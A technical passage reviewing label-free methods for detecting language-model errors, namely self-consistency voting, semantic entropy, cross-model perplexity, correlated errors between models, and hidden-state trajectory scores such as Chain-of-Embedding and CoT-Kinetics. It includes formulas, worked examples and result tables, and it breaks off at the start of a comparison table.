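Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this idea into a method. The program samples $m$ traces, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most common final answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer from trace $i$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if that answer is $a$ and 0 otherwise. The share of traces that reach $\hat{a}$ can serve as its correctness score.

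"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" describes sampling several reasoning traces for each question and choosing the most common final answer. In one example, Henry stops 20 miles into a 60-mile bike trip and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B always chose its most probable token, it subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled traces reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. Voting among 40 samples raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The share of traces that agreed on the final answer was also highly correlated with accuracy.

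Weighting each vote by the trace's length-corrected probability gave 74.1% accuracy, no better than counting all votes equally, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its traces.

As the number of samples grows, the share that give a particular answer approaches the model's probability of producing that answer, summed over every trace that leads to it. Self-consistency is therefore another way to estimate the model's output probabilities. It removes the uncertainty about wording that affects token entropy. More samples make the estimate more precise, but they don't correct the result if the model's most probable answer is wrong.

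### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting is easy when the answers are numbers or letters. When they are sentences, the program must first decide which ones mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a score called semantic entropy:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A small language model trained to recognise implication makes this decision.
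3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy of the groups.

If $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, then

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

Low semantic entropy indicates confidence. Grouping the answers by meaning relies on labels for whether one sentence implies another, not for whether an answer is correct. In a manual check of 300 answers, the grouping was right 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another.

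If the model's probabilities are not available, the fraction of samples in each group can replace $p(c)$. Suppose that ten samples answer the question of when the Titanic sank as follows:

| Answer | Samples | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 4 | A |
| It sank in 1912 | 3 | A |
| 1913 | 2 | B |
| 1915 | 1 | C |

The majority answer is 1912, with a vote share of 0.7. The entropy over the four wordings is 1.28, and the semantic entropy, computed over the three groups, is 0.80. If the three dissenting samples had all been 1913, the vote share would still be 0.7, but the semantic entropy would fall to 0.61, because it also depends on how scattered the minority answers are.

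The grouping can be too strict. If one of the seven samples in group A had been "April 1912", it would imply "1912", but "1912" would not imply April. That sample would form its own group, and semantic entropy would rise to 1.09 even though the sample doesn't conflict with the majority answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar real case, in which a model sometimes gave a full date and sometimes only the year.

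The tests of semantic entropy used ten samples per question and covered trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple mathematics. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. The models were older ones, such as LLaMA 2, that answered in a sentence without a long reasoning trace.

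Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so another run might well give a different answer. They state that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

### When agreement is evidence

Self-consistency rests on the hypothesis that correct reasoning converges on one answer while errors scatter. How much agreement proves depends on how widely the errors scatter. Suppose that a model gives the right answer half the time, and that two samples agree:

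| How the model's errors are distributed | Chance that the agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| Evenly over 999 other whole numbers | 99.9% |
| Evenly over three other options | 75% |
| All on one wrong answer | 50% |

In the last row, an agreed answer is no more or less likely to be right than a single answer. If the model gave that one wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, 84% of agreed answers would be wrong.

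On multiple-choice questions, a model may also favour a position in the list of options. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and sampled 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Some of the agreement between repeated answers therefore comes from an option's position rather than its content. Shuffling the options between samples would remove this effect.

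Ding's main study used 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all 12 conditions but never above 0.6. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini reached the same level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of them, although the two models were about equally accurate overall.

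GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model. A small follow-up tested three Claude models that do reason before answering, using 48 questions with ten samples each. The error rate among high-agreement answers was 20% for Sonnet 4.6, 36% for Opus 4.7 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. Ding also mentions that a few GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled. If the answer key is wrong, a model that keeps giving the right answer will appear confidently wrong, so mistakes in the key inflate the number of confident errors in particular.

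### Errors that survive resampling

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that has the same meaning as all 15 further samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly constant or rose slightly. The errors that repeated sampling can catch therefore become rarer as models grow, which resembles the decline of token entropy on GSM8K among better models.

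They then tested how well existing methods separate each type of error from right answers. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two datasets.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

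Semantic entropy fails on these errors almost by definition. If every sample repeats the same error, the entropy is close to zero, and no correct answer can score better than that. Token probabilities do not have this limitation, yet they do little better. The probes still detect many of these errors, so the hidden states contain information that the samples do not. But the probes need labels, and their AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when they were trained on a different dataset.

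### Consistent errors on financial questions

Tan and colleagues show that consistent errors are hard to detect. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, October 2026) examines how many of a modern model's errors are consistent. The study tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam, and FinQA, which requires calculations from financial tables. FinQA's answers are free-form numbers, and the other three sets are multiple-choice.

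Instead of repeating a question word for word, they altered it in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text. Each type of alteration had three versions, so an observation consists of four answers, one to the original question and three to its variants. If $H$ is the entropy of the four answers, the consistency score is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log 4}$$

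It is 1 when all four agree and 0 when all four differ. The study accepts an answer if the score is at least 0.8. Of 23,170 observations, 2,014 were errors:

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, accepted | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent, rejected | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Consistency is informative, since the rejected answers were wrong almost six times as often as the accepted ones. A reviewer who read only the rejected 10% would find 40% of the errors. But the other 60% are among the accepted answers, so rejecting the inconsistent ones lowers the error rate only from 8.7% to 5.8%. As a two-valued score, with ties counted as half, this test has an AUROC of 0.66.

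Zhang and colleagues argue that a stricter threshold would not help, because raising it from 0.5 to 1 only reduced consistent errors from 7.2% to 5.05% of observations. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because with four answers the score can only be 1, 0.59, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 accepts only unanimous multiple-choice answers. Sampling more answers per question would make the test stricter. A model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time is unanimous in 66% of sets of four but only 12% of sets of twenty. The stricter test would also reject some right answers, because the model doesn't give them every time.

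They also report that 77.7% of the consistent errors show "complete answer collapse", meaning the same wrong answer to every variant, and treat this as the central evidence for a stable failure. But multiple-choice answers had to be unanimous to pass the threshold. The three multiple-choice sets contributed 942 of the 1,213 consistent errors, which is also 77.7%, so the figure seems to be just the share of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice questions.

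The comparison between question sets is more interesting:

| Question set | Errors | Consistent errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% |

FinQA has the highest share of consistent errors. If errors were random, it should have the lowest, because a free-form calculation can go wrong in many ways. The models may misread a table in the same way each time, or follow different conventions from the answer key, such as for signs or rounding. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong.

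All of these percentages come from 800 questions, each repeated many times with different alterations prepared by different models. One misunderstood question could therefore count as a consistent error a dozen times or more, so the results are less precise than 23,170 observations would suggest. Even so, the overall finding agrees with those of Ding and of Tan and colleagues, and it comes from much stronger models than theirs.

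### A second model reads the answer

If a model repeats its mistake, a different model might not make it. Gorbett and Jana use a second model in the cheapest possible way. The first model, the generator, writes an answer $\hat{y}$ of $T$ tokens to the question $x$. The second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer in a single pass and writes nothing. At each position it computes the probability $p_v$ that it would have given to the generator's next token. Cross-model perplexity is

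$$\text{CMP} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\Bigr)$$

This is ordinary perplexity with the verifier's probabilities in place of the generator's. A high value means that the answer surprises the verifier. Cross-model entropy uses the same pass to measure how uncertain the verifier is at each position, whichever token the generator wrote:

$$\text{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_w p_v(w \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\log p_v(w \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

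Suppose the generator writes "It sank in 1913" and gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 0.9. Its own perplexity is 1.29, which looks confident. The verifier gives the first three tokens the same probabilities, but it gives 1913 only 0.02 and 1912 the remaining 0.98. Cross-model perplexity is 3.34, a clear warning. Cross-model entropy is 0.32, even lower than the generator's own entropy of 0.38, because the verifier is almost certain of a different year. Cross-model entropy can therefore detect questions on which the verifier is uncertain, but it misses cases where the verifier confidently disagrees with the generator.

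Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven models with at most 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own entropy. The next table covers only pairs in which the verifier was more than 5 points more accurate than the generator, and also includes two methods that generate more text.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with a source text | TriviaQA without | GSM8K |
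|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Whether the second model gives the same answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

On TriviaQA without a source text, the generator's entropy did as well as either cross-model score. On GSM8K, both scores were only slightly better than the generator's entropy, and asking the second model for its own answer worked far better.

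The MMLU answers were single tokens, while the GSM8K answers included up to 256 tokens of reasoning, and averaging over that many tokens hides the surprising ones. If the verifier gives one token a probability of 0.02 and every other token a probability of 1, cross-model perplexity is 1.015 for 256 tokens and 1.0004 for the 10,000 tokens of a long reasoning trace. In a test on eight pairs, scoring only the final answer's tokens gave an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the whole text. The verifier still had the reasoning in its context, and even a flawed argument makes its conclusion more probable. These results give little reason to expect that cross-model perplexity, as it stands, would work on reasoning models.

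A user also has to choose between the two scores, and the better one varies a lot. With OLMo-7B as generator and Qwen-7B as verifier, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.90 on MMLU. On TriviaQA with a source text, it had an AUROC of only 0.47, while cross-model entropy had 0.84. A user needs labels to pick the right score for a new subject, even though neither score requires them.

Comparing the text of several models' answers can also reveal errors that one model makes consistently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a model's own samples agreed, the other models disagreed with it more if it was wrong than if it was right. A score that added this disagreement to the spread of the model's own samples ranked answers better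 than the spread alone.

### Errors that models share

A second model can expose only the errors it does not share. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova looked at 4,264 items that both GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had answered. If the models' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 45 items. Instead, both were wrong on 282, and both were consistently wrong on 159 of these.

The study reports a ratio of 3.54, but it divides the 159 shared consistent errors by the 45 shared errors of all kinds expected under independence. Counting all 282 shared errors gives a ratio of 6.3. Fewer than 45 shared consistent errors would be expected under independence, so the ratio for consistent errors alone is also higher than 3.54.

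A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a follow-up to the work on cross-model perplexity, helps to interpret these counts. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the first term is 45 shared errors in 4,264 items. If the two models are about equally accurate, each is wrong on about 10% of the items, or roughly 440. The 282 errors they actually share then imply a correlation of about 0.6, and each model was right on only about a third of the items the other got wrong.

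A second model that exposes a third of the errors is still useful, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that comparing models does not detect these failures. The second model may expose more than a third, since two models that are both wrong can still choose different wrong answers. The models are wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent, but this does not show that they have the same misconceptions. Errors can also coincide because some questions are harder than others, though either cause makes it harder for the user to find errors by comparing models.

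Tan and colleagues came to a more optimistic conclusion. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Their criterion is stricter because it requires the wrong answers to match. They also compared a model with a much larger one, on trivia and science questions.

Similar ability probably explains some of the difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they share a developer or architecture or are similar in size. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even across developers. On questions with three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time, but one pair of closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Ding saw a similar pattern across companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were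 both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them.

Choosing a second model from a different family barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim in a test by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana. They had 15 open models of up to 405 billion parameters judge whether fixed claims were true, and read each model's verdict with a linear probe on its hidden states. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

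The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate second model can therefore help more than one with less correlated errors. On average, disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors, close to the rough estimate of a third for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers turned off reasoning in models where it was optional, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

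Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of these they also accept the true one. A program can count those 6 contradictions without an answer key. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept only the false claim, so the program can't distinguish these errors from correct answers.

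The count of contradictions is therefore a lower bound on shared error, and the paper proves that unlabelled verdicts alone cannot give a higher one. When the models gave their verdicts as text, 8% to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false across three of the datasets, but the lower bound was only 2% to 11%. The bound is least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves, because nearly all of their shared errors then produce no contradictions.

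### Whether a second model still counts as self-evaluation

Cross-model perplexity is not self-evaluation in the strict sense defined earlier. The distinction doesn't matter for deciding whether to accept an answer, but it does matter for claims about what information a model has about its own errors. If a verifier detects a wrong answer, that is no evidence that the generator had any sign of its mistake.

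Agreement between repeated answers and agreement between models overlap as methods. Semantic entropy compares repeated answers from one model, but it uses a second model, only to judge whether the answers mean the same thing. A verifier from the generator's model family may share much of its training, and a copy of the generator with a different prompt shares all of it.

Tan and colleagues' experiments suggest that another model's hidden states can be just as useful for detecting errors as those of the model that wrote the answer. They trained probes to detect Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions. A probe on Qwen's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the hidden states of Llama3.2-3B, a smaller model from another company that only read the answers, reached 0.813, and one on Llama3.1-70B reached 0.874. Xiao and colleagues' work on self-knowledge also found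 no clear advantage for a model judging its own answers.

In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, the verifier was always at least as accurate as the model that generated the answers. Qwen-7B gets 90% of GSM8K right, so checking a weaker model's answers against Qwen-7B's is like marking them with an answer key that is 90% correct. A user with access to Qwen-7B could simply use its answers. The main reason to use the weaker model instead is cost, if it is cheaper to run and the stronger model only has to read its answers. No stronger verifier exists for the best model available, and Gorbett and Jana did not test whether a weaker one would help.

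The costs differ greatly. For a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer, each method needs roughly the following in addition to the first answer, if the second model's traces are equally long:

| Method | Tokens to write | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's entropy | 0 | None |
| Cross-model perplexity or entropy | 0 | Second model reads 10,000 tokens |
| Second model's own answer | 10,000 | Compare two answers |
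| Self-consistency, ten traces | 90,000 | Count answers |
| Semantic entropy, ten traces | 90,000 | Compare up to 45 pairs of answers |

Reading takes a model much less compute than writing because it can process all the tokens of a finished text at once instead of one after another. Gorbett and Jana estimate that the methods that write text use ten to a hundred times as much compute per question as cross-model perplexity.

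Sampling can stop early when the answers agree. In Ding's data, stopping at a consensus used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, and the majority answers were wrong equally often. Agreement was therefore useful for deciding when to stop sampling, even though it was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that five or ten samples gave most of the improvement in accuracy. They also suggested using the voted answers as training data, but this would also teach a model any errors it makes consistently.

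These methods also differ in the access they require. Voting and comparing answers need only text, so they work with any closed model. Cross-model perplexity needs token probabilities only from the verifier, so an open model could check a closed one. But if the closed model's developer hides the reasoning trace, the verifier has to judge the final answer to a hard problem without seeing the reasoning or working through the problem itself.

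## Changes in hidden states from layer to layer

Repeating a question or asking a second model takes extra computation. Using hidden states takes very little, because the model already computes them to write its answer. Three related methods use them without training a classifier. Each averages the hidden states over many tokens to get one vector per layer, then measures how this vector changes from layer to layer, so the trajectory runs across layers rather than reasoning steps.

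### Chain-of-Embedding

Wang and colleagues call their method Chain-of-Embedding (CoE). Let $z_l^t$ be the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$, for an answer of $T$ tokens from a model with $L$ layers. The average at each layer is

$$h_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_l^t$$

where $h_0$ is the average before the first layer and $h_L$ the average after the last. For any two of these vectors, let $M$ be the distance and $A$ the angle between them:

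$$M(h_a, h_b) = \|h_b - h_a\|, \qquad A(h_a, h_b) = \arccos\frac{h_a \cdot h_b}{\|h_a\|\,\|h_b\|}$$

One version of the score, CoE-R, is

$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_l, h_{l+1})}{M(h_0, h_L)} - \frac{A(h_l, h_{l+1})}{A(h_0, h_L)}\right)$$

A higher score is supposed to indicate a correct answer. The signs in the score come from labelled data, in which Qwen2-7B-Instruct's correct answers had larger relative distances and smaller relative angles than its wrong ones.

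The division makes answers comparable even if the distance between their start and end points differs. After division, the distances add up to at least 1, because no path is shorter than a straight line, and so do the angles. CoE-R is therefore positive when the trajectory's detour is larger in distance than in direction.

Suppose that a model has two layers and its average hidden state moves from (1, 0) to (0, 2). The straight-line distance is 2.24 and the angle between the two states is 90°. If the path goes through (1, 1), its two steps have lengths of 1 and 1.41, so it is 1.08 times as long as the straight line. Each step turns by 45°, so the angles add up to 90°, a ratio of 1. CoE-R is (1.08 − 1)/2, or about 0.04. If the path instead goes through (0.5, 1), which lies on the straight line, both ratios are 1 and CoE-R is 0, a worse score than the longer path gets.

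The other version, CoE-C, treats each step as a complex number whose length is the distance and whose direction is the angle. It averages these numbers and takes the length of the result:

$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac{1}{L}\left|\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} M(h_l, h_{l+1})\,e^{iA(h_l, h_{l+1})}\right|$$

Wang and colleagues introduced CoE-C because a single abnormally large step can dominate CoE-R. They prove that lengthening one step raises CoE-C by no more than it raises a simplified CoE-R. Their conclusion that CoE-C is more robust doesn't follow from this, because halving every CoE-R score would also halve the effect of an abnormal step without changing the ranking of the answers.

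CoE-C penalises angles that differ between layers, not large angles, because adding the same amount to every angle rotates the whole sum without changing its length. This contradicts the CoE paper's argument that larger angles lower CoE-C, as they do CoE-R. In practice, CoE-C mostly measures distance. For three of the four models in an ablation, distance alone came within 2.4 AUROC points of CoE-C in every subject area, but the gap reached 9 points for Llama2-7B.

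### CoT-Kinetics

Bi and colleagues adapted the idea to large reasoning models. Their score, CoT-Kinetics, averages only the tokens of the reasoning and leaves out the final answer. Write $\bar{q}^i$ for this average at layer $i$, $u_i = \bar{q}^i - \bar{q}^{i-1}$ for the step that leads to it, and $D$ for the distance between the first average and the last. The score uses the size of each step and the change from one step to the next:

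$$\tau^i = \frac{\|u_i\|}{D}, \qquad \kappa^i = \frac{\|u_i - u_{i-1}\|}{D}$$

$$E = \sum_i (\tau^i + \kappa^i) - \gamma H$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the token probabilities and $\gamma$ is a weight that somebody has to choose.

CoT-Kinetics has no angle term, so it gives detours higher scores even more consistently than CoE-R does. The table adds a third coordinate to the example above so a path can leave the plane. All three paths go from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0). The CoT-Kinetics column leaves out entropy.

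| Middle point | CoE-R | CoE-C | CoT-Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1, 0), on the straight line | 0.00 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1, 0), a detour within the plane | 0.04 | 1.21 | 1.53 |
| (0.5, 1, 0.5), a detour out of the plane | −0.01 | 1.18 | 1.54 |

Each of the three formulas ranks the three paths in a different order. CoE-R ranks the detour out of the plane last, because the extra turning outweighs the extra distance, while CoT-Kinetics ranks it first. A statement such as "right answers take a longer route" is therefore too vague to determine which formula to use.

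The two geometric terms of CoT-Kinetics also overlap. If each step is at right angles to the one before, Pythagoras' theorem gives $(\kappa^i)^2 = (\tau^i)^2 + (\tau^{i-1})^2$, so the change between steps adds no information beyond the sizes of the steps.

### GeoR

*The Geometry of Reasoning*, which proposes GeoR, has the same eleven authors as *CoT-Kinetics*. According to its abstract, GeoR again combines first-order changes across layers (the steps) with second-order changes (the changes between steps). It then uses the "cross-entropy of reasoning progress" to normalise this measure for the question's difficulty. The abstract calls this adjustment "calibration", but doesn't mean calibrated probabilities.

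If "normalise" means dividing by difficulty, GeoR avoids one problem with CoT-Kinetics, which is that the ranking of answers can depend on $\gamma$. Suppose one answer has a movement of 1.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has a movement of 1.2 and an uncertainty of 0.3. With subtraction, the first answer scores higher when $\gamma = 1$ (1.0 to 0.9), but the second scores higher when $\gamma = 2$ (0.6 to 0.5). With division, the second scores higher for any positive $\gamma$, because multiplying every uncertainty by the same constant doesn't change the order.

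The abstract reports that GeoR consistently outperformed earlier methods in AUROC, AUPR and FPR@95 across eight reasoning models and seven benchmarks. It gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

### Results on ordinary language models

Wang and colleagues tested CoE on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. None was a large reasoning model, although the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows AUROC averaged over the seven models.

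| Subject area | Entropy | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K, MATH) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning (CommonsenseQA, TheoremQA) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

These are clear improvements over entropy. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, computing the score took only about a millisecond per answer, while generating the answer took 12.6 seconds.

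However, the separation is much weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the distributions of distance and angle for right and wrong answers "do not overlap" in any of the four areas, which would mean that some rule based on distance and angle could separate them perfectly. But for the model in question, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the two CoE scores had AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.77.

Another experiment compared CoE with ITI and MIND, two methods that use classifiers trained to detect factual errors. On TruthfulQA, which supplied ITI's training data, ITI reached an AUROC of 0.83 and CoE-C reached 0.75. On GSM8K, MATH and TheoremQA, the two classifiers performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.51, while CoE scored 0.60 to 0.75.

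CoE therefore beats classifiers trained on the wrong kind of question, but those are a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues' probes, trained on mathematics, had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.83 on GSM8K for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In Bi and colleagues' tests of the same model and dataset, the better version of CoE reached 0.64. The tasks differ somewhat, since the probes judged intermediate answers, but a difference of almost 20 points suggests that suitable labels help a lot.

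### Results on reasoning models

The next table shows the AUROC of CoT-Kinetics for four reasoning models, with its lead over entropy in points.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TheoremQA | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.773 (+5.4) | 0.643 (0.0) | 0.544 (0.0) | 0.681 (+1.7) | 0.625 (+0.2) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.763 (+8.3) | 0.774 (+2.7) | 0.507 (+1.1) | 0.743 (+1.0) | 0.619 (+2.0) |
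| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.681 (+7.9) | 0.747 (0.0) | 0.606 (+0.3) | 0.735 (+1.6) | 0.605 (+0.7) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.616 (+6.5) | 0.793 (0.0) | 0.527 (0.0) | 0.791 (+1.0) | 0.659 (−0.2) |

On GSM8K, CoT-Kinetics improves substantially on entropy. For the smallest model, AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.773. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the threshold that keeps 95% of right answers let through 67% of the wrong ones, compared with 79% for entropy. On TheoremQA, the smallest model's AUROC was 0.544 with CoT-Kinetics and 0.543 with entropy, so neither is much use there. On the other three datasets, CoT-Kinetics led by at most 2.7 points.

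For larger models on GSM8K, CoT-Kinetics's lead over entropy varied from 9.5 points on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to 3.6 on QwQ-32B and 0.8 on R1-Distill-Llama-70B. QwQ-32B made only about 47 errors, so the standard error of its AUROC is roughly 3.5 points and the 3.6-point lead could be due to chance. In tests on 250 school mathematics problems per language, CoT-Kinetics's lead on the 7-billion-parameter model was 5.9 points in Chinese, 1.1 in French and 0.3 in German.

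Wang and colleagues found that CoE's advantage over other scores was larger on hard problems, and suggested that these problems produce more complex and informative paths. CoT-Kinetics showed the opposite pattern, with nearly all of its advantage on school mathematics and almost none on university mathematics.

CoE itself did worse on reasoning models than on ordinary ones. On all four of these models, it still beat entropy on GSM8K, but both versions of CoE scored below entropy on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The MMLU result reverses the earlier one, mainly because entropy works much better on these models, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 instead of an average of 0.55.

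The choice between the two versions of CoE also made a large difference. The AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on CommonsenseQA was 0.52 with CoE-R and 0.74 with CoE-C. For R1-Distill-Llama-70B on GSM8K, it was 0.62 with CoE-R and 0.36 with CoE-C. A user can't tell which version to trust without some labelled answers.

### Which tokens to average

CoT-Kinetics differs from CoE both in its formula and in the tokens that it averages. Bi and colleagues also ran CoT-Kinetics with the average over all output tokens, which is how CoE defines it. The results on GSM8K separate the two changes:

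| Model | CoE-R | CoT-Kinetics, all output tokens | CoT-Kinetics, reasoning tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.742 | 0.705 | 0.773 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.710 | 0.709 | 0.763 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.630 | 0.614 | 0.681 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.596 | 0.556 | 0.616 |

When it used all output tokens, CoT-Kinetics was no better than CoE-R on any of the four models and clearly worse on two. Its lead comes from leaving out the final answer, not from the new formula. CoE-R might improve just as much if it used only the reasoning tokens, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

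Using the hidden state of the last reasoning token instead of an average gave AUROCs of 0.593 to 0.719, between those of the other two options.

### How CoT-Kinetics sets its entropy weight

The paper describes $\gamma$ as a scaling factor that brings the entropy term to the same magnitude as the geometric terms. It doesn't give a value or a rule for choosing one. An ablation on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose scores match those for GSM8K, suggests that the choice matters a lot:

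| Terms in the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.680 |
| Step size | 0.744 |
| Change between steps | 0.741 |
| Step size and change between steps | 0.752 |
| Step size and entropy | 0.697 |
| Change between steps and entropy | 0.701 |
| All three | 0.763 |

Adding entropy to either geometric term alone lowers AUROC by 4 to 5 points, but adding it to both together raises AUROC by 1 point. Bi and colleagues conclude that all three terms are necessary. The pattern is odd because an extra term can never reduce AUROC on the same data if it has the best weight. Setting entropy's weight $\gamma$ to zero would restore the score without entropy, so $\gamma$ must have been too large in the two combinations that got worse.

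One likely reason is that all the runs used the same $\gamma$. The sum of the two geometric terms is larger than either term alone and probably varies more between answers, so a weight that suits the sum gives entropy too much influence when only one term is used. The two low scores are close to that of entropy alone, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, roughly doubling entropy's influence can lower CoT-Kinetics's score by more than its 5-point lead over CoE-R for this model.

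On CommonsenseQA and TheoremQA, the AUROCs of CoT-Kinetics and entropy differ by 0.0004 or less in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on CommonsenseQA, for example, they are 0.7471 and 0.7468, while CoE-R's is 0.52. Entropy seems to have determined nearly all of CoT-Kinetics' ranking of answers in these cases, but not on GSM8K. Either entropy varied much more between answers on these two datasets than on GSM8K, or $\gamma$ was larger.

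$\gamma$ can be set without labels, for instance by giving the geometric and entropy terms the same standard deviation over a batch of unlabelled answers. But if it was set by trying several values and keeping the one with the best AUROC, the method used labels, as CoE did to choose its signs. We can't tell from the results which way $\gamma$ was set.

### The same scores in later tests

Jiang and colleagues compared CoE and CoT-Kinetics with their own method, TRACED, which uses labelled traces to analyse movement from token to token. The table shows AUROC on GSM8K. The methods in the two right-hand columns learned from labels.

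| Model | Mean log-probability | CoE | CoT-Kinetics | Linear probe | TRACED |
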